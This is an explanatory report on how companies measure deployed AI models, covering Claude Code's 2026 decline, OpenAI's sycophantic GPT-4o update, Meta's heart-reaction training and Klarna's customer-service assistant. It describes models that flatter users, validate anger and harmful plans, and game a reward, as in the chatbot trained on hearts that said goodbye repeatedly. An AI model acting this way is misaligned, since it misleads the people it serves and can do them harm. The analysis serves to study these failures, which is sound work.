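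The problems of 2026 came from the software surrounding the model, so better tests of the model servers would not have caught them. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) and to test the effect of each line. It will observe any change that might reduce the model's intelligence for a period, then release it to customers gradually. Engineers also had Claude review the faulty code. When they included the other code it interacted with, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is adding that context to its review tool.

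Outsiders can test the whole product too. An independent tracker described in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* runs the latest public version of Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day. Its developers started it because of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. Because the tracker runs the same program that customers use, it can detect faults that a test of the API would miss.

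Small declines are still hard to detect. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and Claude normally passed 55% of them, one day's score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Detecting a fall of 3 points would take about 4,300 tasks before the change and another 4,300 after it, or 87 days for each set at that pace, whereas Anthropic's length limit lasted four days. Anthropic does not specify whether its 3% was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. Running the same tasks with and without a change reduces the number needed, but only the company can do that before release.

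Frequent testing also creates false alarms. A daily test at 5% significance will wrongly report a change about 18 times a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats live monitoring as the task of detecting when a stable pattern ends, where reducing false alarms generally means taking longer to detect a real change. It also notes that the change may be in the prompts, tools or safety policy rather than the model, as it was in Claude Code.

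A much cheaper method looks for any change at all, without judging whether the answers are good. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely candidates. These values vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring groups of 24 requests:

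S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The researchers reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and might expect to stay the same. The researchers name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed how many were real.

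The researchers estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on a small set of algebra questions. In controlled tests, their method also detected much smaller changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also treats the problem as a trade-off between accuracy and cost.

The method requires an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. It would also be a poor way to find a rare routing fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a group of 24 requests has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Even then, the average would usually combine one abnormal result with 23 normal ones.

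### Users' criticism and Anthropic's explanation

Some customers thought Anthropic took too long to acknowledge the problems. In September 2025, a programmer complained in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), of worse edits, lost context and contradictions over several weeks. Anthropic published its notice describing the routing fault on 9 September, about five weeks after the fault began. Willison (2025), an independent developer, noted that the company had already reported faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

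The criticism was stronger in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later said that it had made some changes to reduce delays and save tokens, and had listed them in its public record of updates. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the effort setting changed. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy".

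Anthropic says it began investigating in early March, but that the complaints at first looked like normal variation and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different customers at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also describes symptoms that varied widely with the date and the features people used.

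This explains the delay over the deletion bug better than the delay over the effort setting. Anthropic knew when it had lowered the default effort, and its own tests had shown slightly worse results. It therefore already had a likely cause when users said that Claude Code had become less intelligent. The company spent more than a month on notices and menus before restoring the old default.

Many users also suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality because it was short of computing power. The company denied this in both postmortems, although it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Neither postmortem contains evidence of deliberate rationing. However, Anthropic made two of the 2026 changes to save time or processing, so trying to be more efficient contributed to the decline even if nobody intended to make Claude worse.

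The size of the decline is uncertain. Kennedy told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, a figure combining defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Fortune cites Veracode, a security company, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, 51% with Opus 4.1 and 50% with Sonnet 4.5. These results are almost equal and compare different models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic's account confirms this but gives no overall measure of the decline.

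### Similar cases at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, between Anthropic's two cases. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither staff use nor the main product metrics had immediately shown a problem. The team then checked whether hourly user retention, the share of people who keep using the product, varied with the model, software version, time of day, subscription plan or hardware behind each request. Older hardware appeared to perform slightly worse, and direct tests on each type of hardware supported this, so OpenAI removed the older hardware.

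The team also added a feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. One fault made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Results also got worse each time Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space, and more sessions were doing this. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as customers, about six months before Anthropic promised a similar step.

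Users had also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's latency figures had improved. In some of the reported sessions, Codex was retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, which can slow the whole task even when each model call is fast. OpenAI found no single large fault that explained a steady decline, and noted that customers were connecting Codex to more outside tools, which could also affect results. An investigation prompted by complaints may therefore find real faults that explain only some of the complaints.

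A shorter case followed in May 2026. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's notices about reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users". The company began investigating on 15 May, applied a remedy within about eight and a half hours, and declared recovery on 17 May. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, as saying two issues could explain about 48 hours of worse results. OpenAI reset customers' usage limits but published no postmortem, so outsiders can't tell what the issues were or how many people they affected.

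In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a staff member told users that a recent fix had addressed the problem. Several replied that the problem continued. One user who tried the model again could not tell whether it had improved, and later decided that it had not. Individual users see too few answers to distinguish a small decline from bad luck, and without a published measurement they have little other evidence.

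The most recent notice of this kind is OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October. It listed three API components and classified the incident as degraded performance. The first update mentioned only "a potential issue", so customers could not tell from it whether to expect slower answers or worse ones.

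## User approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic learned of several faults from users' complaints, but in April 2025 users' ratings misled OpenAI. People who tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, liked it in tests, so OpenAI released it to everyone and had to withdraw it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

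### How an A/B test compares two versions

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test of a promising update with a small number of users. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version (A) or the new one (B) and compares the two groups over the same days. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any difference too large to be due to chance should come from the update. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

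Ratings and preferences are stated signals, because users say what they think. In a side-by-side comparison, one user sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The usual formulas are:

thumbs-up share = thumbs-up ÷ (thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

win rate of B = comparisons in which users prefer B ÷ all comparisons with a preference

ChatGPT showed users such pairs of answers millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

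Usage patterns are behavioural signals, which a company infers from what people do. They cover everyone in the test, including those who never press a rating button, but like ratings, each can have more than one explanation.

| Signal | Type | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Stated | The answer helped | The answer was pleasant to read |
| Thumbs-down | Stated | The answer was wrong | The answer was right but unwelcome |
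| Retry | Behavioural | The first answer failed | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Edited request | Behavioural | The assistant misunderstood | The user thought of something to add |
| Abandoned conversation | Behavioural | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| Return the next day | Behavioural | The assistant is useful | The user has come to depend on it |

OpenAI's account doesn't specify which usage patterns it counted. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

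### From release to rollback

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations also looked good.

Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model before launch, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The warning seems clearer in the newspaper's account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

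The two accounts agree on how OpenAI decided to launch the update. None of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so testers had only their impressions as evidence against the update, while several metrics favoured it. OpenAI launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. It could have measured sycophancy directly, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

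OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

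Two things could help explain why users approved of HH in the test and then objected so strongly. A thumbs-up share gives mild approval and strong dislike the same weight, so a version can win the test even if a minority find it intolerable. Approval can also wear off, and a compliment that pleases someone at first may irritate them a few days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and given too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

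The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. GG's original release had not led to a comparable outcry.

### Ratings as a training reward and as a launch measure

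In reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Once the model was finished, OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to help decide whether to launch it.

Using one signal for both purposes removes an independent check. Suppose a rating depends on how useful an answer is and on how much it flatters the user:

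change in thumbs-up share = effect of usefulness + effect of flattery

One candidate's approval share might rise by 4 points because it is more useful. Another's might also rise by 4, losing 1 point because it is less useful and gaining 5 because it is more flattering. Training on ratings rewards both changes equally, and an A/B test on ratings scores both candidates equally. To tell them apart, the company needs a measure that flattery doesn't raise, such as a test with known answers, an evaluation of sycophancy or an expert's judgment.

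Keeping user ratings out of training would reduce flattery but not eliminate it. If a company builds many candidate models and launches the one with the best ratings, it still selects for flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including the new reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The newspaper reported more simply that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

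An outside ranking can have the same weakness. LM Arena is a public site where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. According to the report that Low reproduces, early versions of GPT-4o, trained heavily on user preferences, improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Visitors to the site were making the same kind of choice that OpenAI had trained the model to win, so a high rank there was weak evidence of quality.

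*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled example from Meta, whose AI chatbot lets users add a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to an answer. The researchers trained one model to predict which answers would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward when training the chatbot. They trained versions with three different weights on this reward and compared them in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

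| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the high weight led by 28% on hearts but was the least helpful of the three by the score that Meta had trained on expert judgments. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training led the chatbot to say goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason, and to ask about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Han and colleagues found it by reading the chatbot's answers. They recommend using predicted hearts to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction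 following and safety.

### A higher approval rate and twice the harm

A hypothetical A/B test shows how approval can rise while a serious fault gets worse. Each version gives a million answers, and users rate 1% of them.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs-up share | 80% | 84% |
| Answers endorsing a harmful plan | 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |
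| Harmful endorsements that users rated | 10 | 20 |

The last row assumes that users rate these answers as often as any others. If all 20 people who rated a harmful endorsement from the new version gave it a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up share would be only 0.2 points lower than if all 20 had approved. Nobody could therefore detect the change from the ratings, even if every affected user recognised the danger. An average also hid the faults at Anthropic, but those answers tended to annoy people. Someone told that their plan is excellent may well press thumbs-up, so a harmful endorsement can raise the score.

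The two changes also require very different sample sizes to detect. By the sample-size formula used for Claude's ratings, detecting the rise in approval from 80% to 84% takes about 1,400 ratings per version, while detecting the rise in harmful endorsements from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 answers per version. A person or a program has to check each of those answers for harmful endorsements. A short test can therefore detect the rise in approval but miss the rise in harmful endorsements.

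If the company launches the new version and it gives 100 million answers a day, users will receive 100,000 more harmful endorsements daily. The figures do not show how many points of approval would justify that. One solution is to set a separate limit for harmful endorsements and block any version that exceeds it, whatever its ratings. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative.

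### Who rates, and what they can judge

In Meta's data, about one answer in a thousand received a heart, and hearts were concentrated in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. When users react to so few answers, the thumbs-up share can change just because different people are rating. Suppose users give 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If a more flattering version prompts 25 more people to press thumbs-up and the number of thumbs-down stays the same, the share rises from 80% to 84% (105 of 125), although nobody who was dissatisfied has become satisfied.

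People usually rate an answer within moments of reading it, when they can tell whether it was clear, polite and relevant, but often not whether a medical claim is true or a business plan will fail. If the user asks about a quarrel, the assistant has heard only one side, and the user may not notice what the answer leaves out. Users also tend not to reward a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised valid refusals, and that filtering the training data barely reduced the problem.

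Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had set up to do one or the other.

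Across the three experiments, participants rated the affirming answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. After receiving them, participants were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and more convinced that they had been right. Some described the affirming assistant as "objective" or "fair". In the live chats, people who had talked to it were 13% more willing to return. The live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, showed the smallest effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. They also measured what participants intended to do, and did not follow participants afterwards.

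Real ratings show a related pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The thumbs-up share was higher than average for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgments to the assistant, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions. It was also higher than average for conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

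However, the share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgments in ways that were not true to themselves. In these conversations, users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings can therefore detect harm that users have already recognised, but a user who still believes something false has no reason to complain about it.

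These data don't prove that the distorting answers caused the high ratings. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative answers to the same users, and people who seek this kind of conversation may rate more generously. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference. This did not change the share of problematic answers much, so the model did not share the strong bias of the raw ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

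### What ratings and return visits predict

Ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and engineers can use a cluster of them to find a fault that no tester foresaw. Users were also right about the April update, and their complaints helped OpenAI recognise in a weekend a problem its evaluations had missed. Reading complaints takes longer than counting ratings, but it shows what people object to.

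Ratings also predict whether people will keep using a product. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in their second week, adjusting for other factors such as how many prompts each person had sent.

| Change on the first day | Change in the odds of staying active |
|---|---|
| Share of hearts 10 points higher | +8% |
| Share of thumbs-up 10 points higher | +5% |
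| Share of thumbs-down 10 points higher | −7% |

These are changes in odds, the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If 40% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. The association is modest, and it doesn't show that a company could keep more customers by collecting more hearts.

A return visit also doesn't prove that earlier visits helped the user. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That interpretation is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to write invoices, but less convincing for someone who returns every night to hear that their family is conspiring against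 them.

OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before the April update. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so heavy use was not necessarily the cause. But the result means a company can't treat more use as a sign that its users are better off.

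OpenAI still put weight on return visits and user preferences. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low reproduces. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

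Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026. Many had formed attachments to it and disliked the stronger safeguards in its successor. A metric based only on return visits would count them among OpenAI's most satisfied customers, whether or not the model was good for them.

### Measuring sycophancy in real conversations

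Researchers can also examine the assistant's behaviour directly instead of relying on whether users liked its answers, as Anthropic did in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it by unique user, leaving about 639,000. A classifier then selected 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to accept a job.

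Another automatic check assessed sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations, so they accounted for roughly 1,100 of the 3,400 flagged, more than any other subject.

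The study also identified a likely reason, which is that users push back more in relationship conversations. They challenged Claude's view in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The share of thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed this pattern, because a user who has just talked Claude into agreeing has little reason to complain.

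The percentages depend on the accuracy of the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it wrongly marked 3% of sound conversations as sycophantic, those errors would account for almost a third of the 9%. Staff checked a small number of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The grader also had only the user's side of the story, so it could judge whether Claude was too quick to call a partner manipulative, but not whether the partner was manipulative.

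Anthropic used the findings to write synthetic conversations about relationships for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave both models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded how they continued. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

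Training used artificial conversations and testing used real ones, which keeps training and testing partly separate. But a Claude model also graded the answers during training, so both could miss the same problems. The test conversations came from users who had pressed the feedback button, and Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had done badly. Halving the rate in that set doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations also halved.

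## Resolution and satisfaction: Klarna's customer-service assistant

Success is easier to define in customer service than in personal advice because the customer usually has a specific problem, such as a missing refund. Companies can therefore try to count solved problems as well as collect ratings. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has published both kinds of figures.

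On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced results from the first month of its assistant, which used OpenAI's technology. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and had done the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna reported that customer satisfaction was "on par" with that for human staff and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. They could still choose to talk to a person.

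### Containment and resolution

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations. It passes 300 of them to a person and handles the other 700 alone. Of those 700 customers, 140 return within a week with the same problem and another 60 give up.

| Indicator | Usual calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations that never reach a person ÷ all conversations | 70% |
| Escalation rate | Conversations passed to a person ÷ all conversations | 30% |
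| Repeat-contact rate | Conversations followed by another about the same problem within a set time ÷ conversations in the group | 20% of the 700 |
| Resolution rate | Conversations in which the assistant solved the problem ÷ all conversations | At most 50% |
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | Satisfied survey replies ÷ all survey replies | Depends on who replies |

Some of the remaining 500 customers may have accepted a wrong answer or complained elsewhere, so the resolution rate is at most 50%. A company that counted every contained conversation as resolved would overstate the resolution rate by at least 20 percentage points.

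Failures can even increase the number of conversations the assistant handles. If the company counts the 140 returns as new conversations and the assistant handles 98 of them alone, its total rises from 700 to 798, out of 1,140 conversations. Containment is still 70%, but the total looks more impressive.

The repeat-contact rate can also fall because customers give up. If 35 of the 140 returning customers did so, repeat contacts would fall by 25% even if the assistant solved no more problems. Klarna attributed its 25% drop to more accurate resolution. Its announcement doesn't include the starting rate, how soon a customer must return to count as a repeat contact, or the number of customers who gave up, so outsiders can't check that explanation.

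A high escalation rate is not necessarily bad. A customer who reports a fraudulent purchase may be best served by an assistant that immediately transfers them to a human agent. If managers set a target for containment, staff can meet it by making human agents harder to reach.

### Who decides that a problem is solved

A company can count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't return within a week, if the assistant closes the case, if staff who review the conversation judge it solved, or if the customer says it was. The first method counts customers who gave up as successes, and the second relies on the assistant's assessment of its own work. Reviewers can check an answer against company policy, but they may not know whether a refund arrived.

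Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a survey of customers who have contacted the company's first-line support by phone or chat. The survey's Contact Resolution indicator measures whether support effectively resolved the customer's reason for getting in touch, and its CSAT indicator measures satisfaction with the support. The passage gives no scores, and Klarna may have used different definitions for its 2024 announcement.

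Surveys have their own bias, because customers who gave up may not answer them. The table continues the example of the 700 contained conversations, with invented response rates.

| Customer's outcome | Customers | Survey replies | Satisfied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Returned within a week | 140 | 14 | 4 |
| Gave up | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Even if everyone who replies reports the outcome correctly, the survey shows a resolution rate of 88% (100 of 114), although the assistant solved 71% of these customers' problems. CSAT is 82%. It would have been 70% if everyone had replied, assuming the same satisfaction rates in the first two groups and no satisfied customers among those who gave up.

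As with thumbs ratings, customers often answer the survey before they know the outcome, such as whether a refund arrives. A second survey after the promised date would help, although fewer people would probably answer it.

### Easier cases for the assistant

Klarna's assistant and human staff probably handled different kinds of problem, which weakens the evidence from their "on par" satisfaction scores. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive (2025) that the assistant was taking frequent, simple requests, and that satisfaction generally stays steady when a company automates the right ones.

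An outside test supports this. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), the software writer Gergely Orosz describes buying an item through Klarna and asking the assistant about it. It always answered within 20 seconds, mostly by repeating or summarising Klarna's documentation and adding details of the order. It also handled his native Hungarian well. When he asked about something outside its scope, it quickly passed him to a person. He tried for 15 minutes to get it to invent an answer, but could not.

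This was one person's trial, so it can't provide a resolution rate, but it shows how caution can affect the averages. An assistant that passes on whatever it can't answer from the documentation will make fewer mistakes and leave human staff with a larger share of the difficult problems.

The next table uses invented figures to show how large the effect could be. In this example, customers are more satisfied with human agents than with the assistant on both easy and difficult problems.

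| | Assistant | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 1,800, with 84% satisfied | 400, with 92% satisfied |
| Difficult cases | 200, with 44% satisfied | 600, with 72% satisfied |
| All cases | 2,000, with 80% satisfied | 1,000, with 80% satisfied |

The overall scores are equal only because nine-tenths of the assistant's cases are easy. If people and the assistant each handled all 3,000 cases, with their satisfaction rates for each type of case unchanged, people would satisfy 87% of customers and the assistant 73%.

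Klarna's staffing figures offer a rough check on whether this happened. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, wrote that outside firms had employed an average of 3,000 full-time staff for Klarna's customer service. If the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of only 700 of those people (23%), its chats probably needed much less work than those left to staff.

However, Orosz reads the 700 as the number of people working at any moment. Covering the whole day in three shifts would then take 2,100 people, or 70% of the 3,000, which is close to the assistant's share of chats. On that reading, the figures don't suggest that the assistant handles easier cases. The 3,000 may also include people who answer phones, and the announcement doesn't explain how Klarna calculated the 700.

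The fall from 11 minutes to under 2 may similarly overstate the time saved if the assistant handles mostly easy cases. Suppose people used to spend 5 minutes on an easy case and 23 on a difficult one, and two-thirds of cases were easy, for an average of 11 minutes. If the assistant now resolves the easy cases in 2 minutes, it saves 3 minutes on each, not the 9 suggested by comparing 2 minutes with the old average. Klarna did not specify in its announcement whether the new figure covers all customers or only those the assistant served. Some of the saving may also come from shorter queues, which would benefit customers even if the answers were no better.

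### A fair comparison

To compare the assistant fairly with people, Klarna would have to assign each new chat at random to one or the other before either had seen it, as in an A/B test. Customers in the assistant's group could still ask for a person, but their cases would have to stay in that group's results. Otherwise the comparison would exclude the assistant's most difficult cases and overstate its performance.

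Klarna would then follow both groups for the same period, perhaps a month, and count repeat contacts by phone and email as well as chat. Reviewers who didn't know who had first handled a case could check a random sample of cases, including those of customers who never answered a survey. Separate results for refunds, disputes and other subjects would show where human agents did better.

Klarna would have enough customers for this comparison. By the sample-size formula used for Claude's ratings, detecting a fall in resolution from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 cases in each group. If 2.3 million conversations were two-thirds of a month's chats, Klarna had about 115,000 chats a day, enough to fill both groups in three hours. Following the customers and checking the outcomes would take much longer.

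Neither the 2024 announcement nor Orosz's test involved random assignment. They show that the assistant could handle many routine requests quickly, but they can't show that it served customers as well as a person would have.

### Later figures and falling costs

Klarna continued to publish figures for the assistant in 2025. The June column comes from Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025), and the November figure comes from CXM's (2025) report on an earnings call.

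| | February 2024 | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per month | 2.3 million conversations | About 1.3 million interactions | Not given |
| Equivalent full-time staff | 700 | 800 | 853 |
| Time to resolve | Under 2 minutes, from 11 | Under 2 minutes, from 12 | Not given |
| Drop in repeat inquiries | 25% | 25% | Not given |

Between the first two dates, volume fell by 43% while the number of equivalent staff rose by 14%. The assistant may have taken on longer and more difficult cases, or Klarna may have changed how it counted conversations or staff. The unchanged 25% may repeat the launch figure, since a new measurement would be unlikely to give exactly the same result.

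Klarna also pointed to lower costs. CX Dive reports that the company's customer-service costs per transaction fell by 40%, from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025, but that period began about a year before the assistant's launch. Fintech Takes found in Klarna's filing for its stock-market listing that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. These costs fell by 16% in the year before the launch and 15% in the year after it. The assistant can't explain the first fall, though it may have contributed to the second.

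The key highlights of Klarna's more recent *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cover revenue, profit, merchants and card users, but not resolution or customer satisfaction. In November 2026, Klarna announced a new personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). It shares the name "Klarna AI-assistant" with the customer-service assistant, so future counts under that name may combine shopping requests with customer service.

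### Klarna's renewed interest in human staff

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. According to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

The early indicators may not have captured a decline in quality. Klarna had reported equal satisfaction, faster resolution and fewer repeat contacts, yet its chief executive was now dissatisfied. Later that month, Klarna still claimed in its first-quarter release, reproduced in Finextra's *Klarna reports fourth profitable quarter before one time costs take a bite* (2025), that it had maintained satisfaction levels.

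Both statements could be true, because an overall score can hide a sharp decline in a small group, perhaps in this case the customers with the hardest problems.

The other reading is that Klarna chose to offer human service as well for business reasons. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". The new scheme had only two freelance workers at the time. In June, Siemiatkowski presented human service as a premium offer and said of the apparent contradiction that "two things can be true at the same time" (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

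Orosz describes an older case that combines both motives. An engineer told him that Citibank had automated 95% of its phone support requests over two years, starting around 2008. Despite the high rate of automation, the bank realised that the system annoyed customers and might drive away valuable ones, so it connected those customers directly to people.

Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the "few thousand" people whom Klarna employed through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He also spoke of investing in "the quality of the human support". His complaint about quality may therefore have referred to the outsourced staff as well as the assistant.

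The continued growth in the assistant's reported workload is more consistent with a business choice than with a retreat from AI, but it doesn't show whether quality had fallen. To settle that, Klarna would need to publish resolution and repeat-contact rates for each type of problem, starting before the launch, for both the assistant and human staff.

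## Blocked exchanges: Anthropic's safety classifiers

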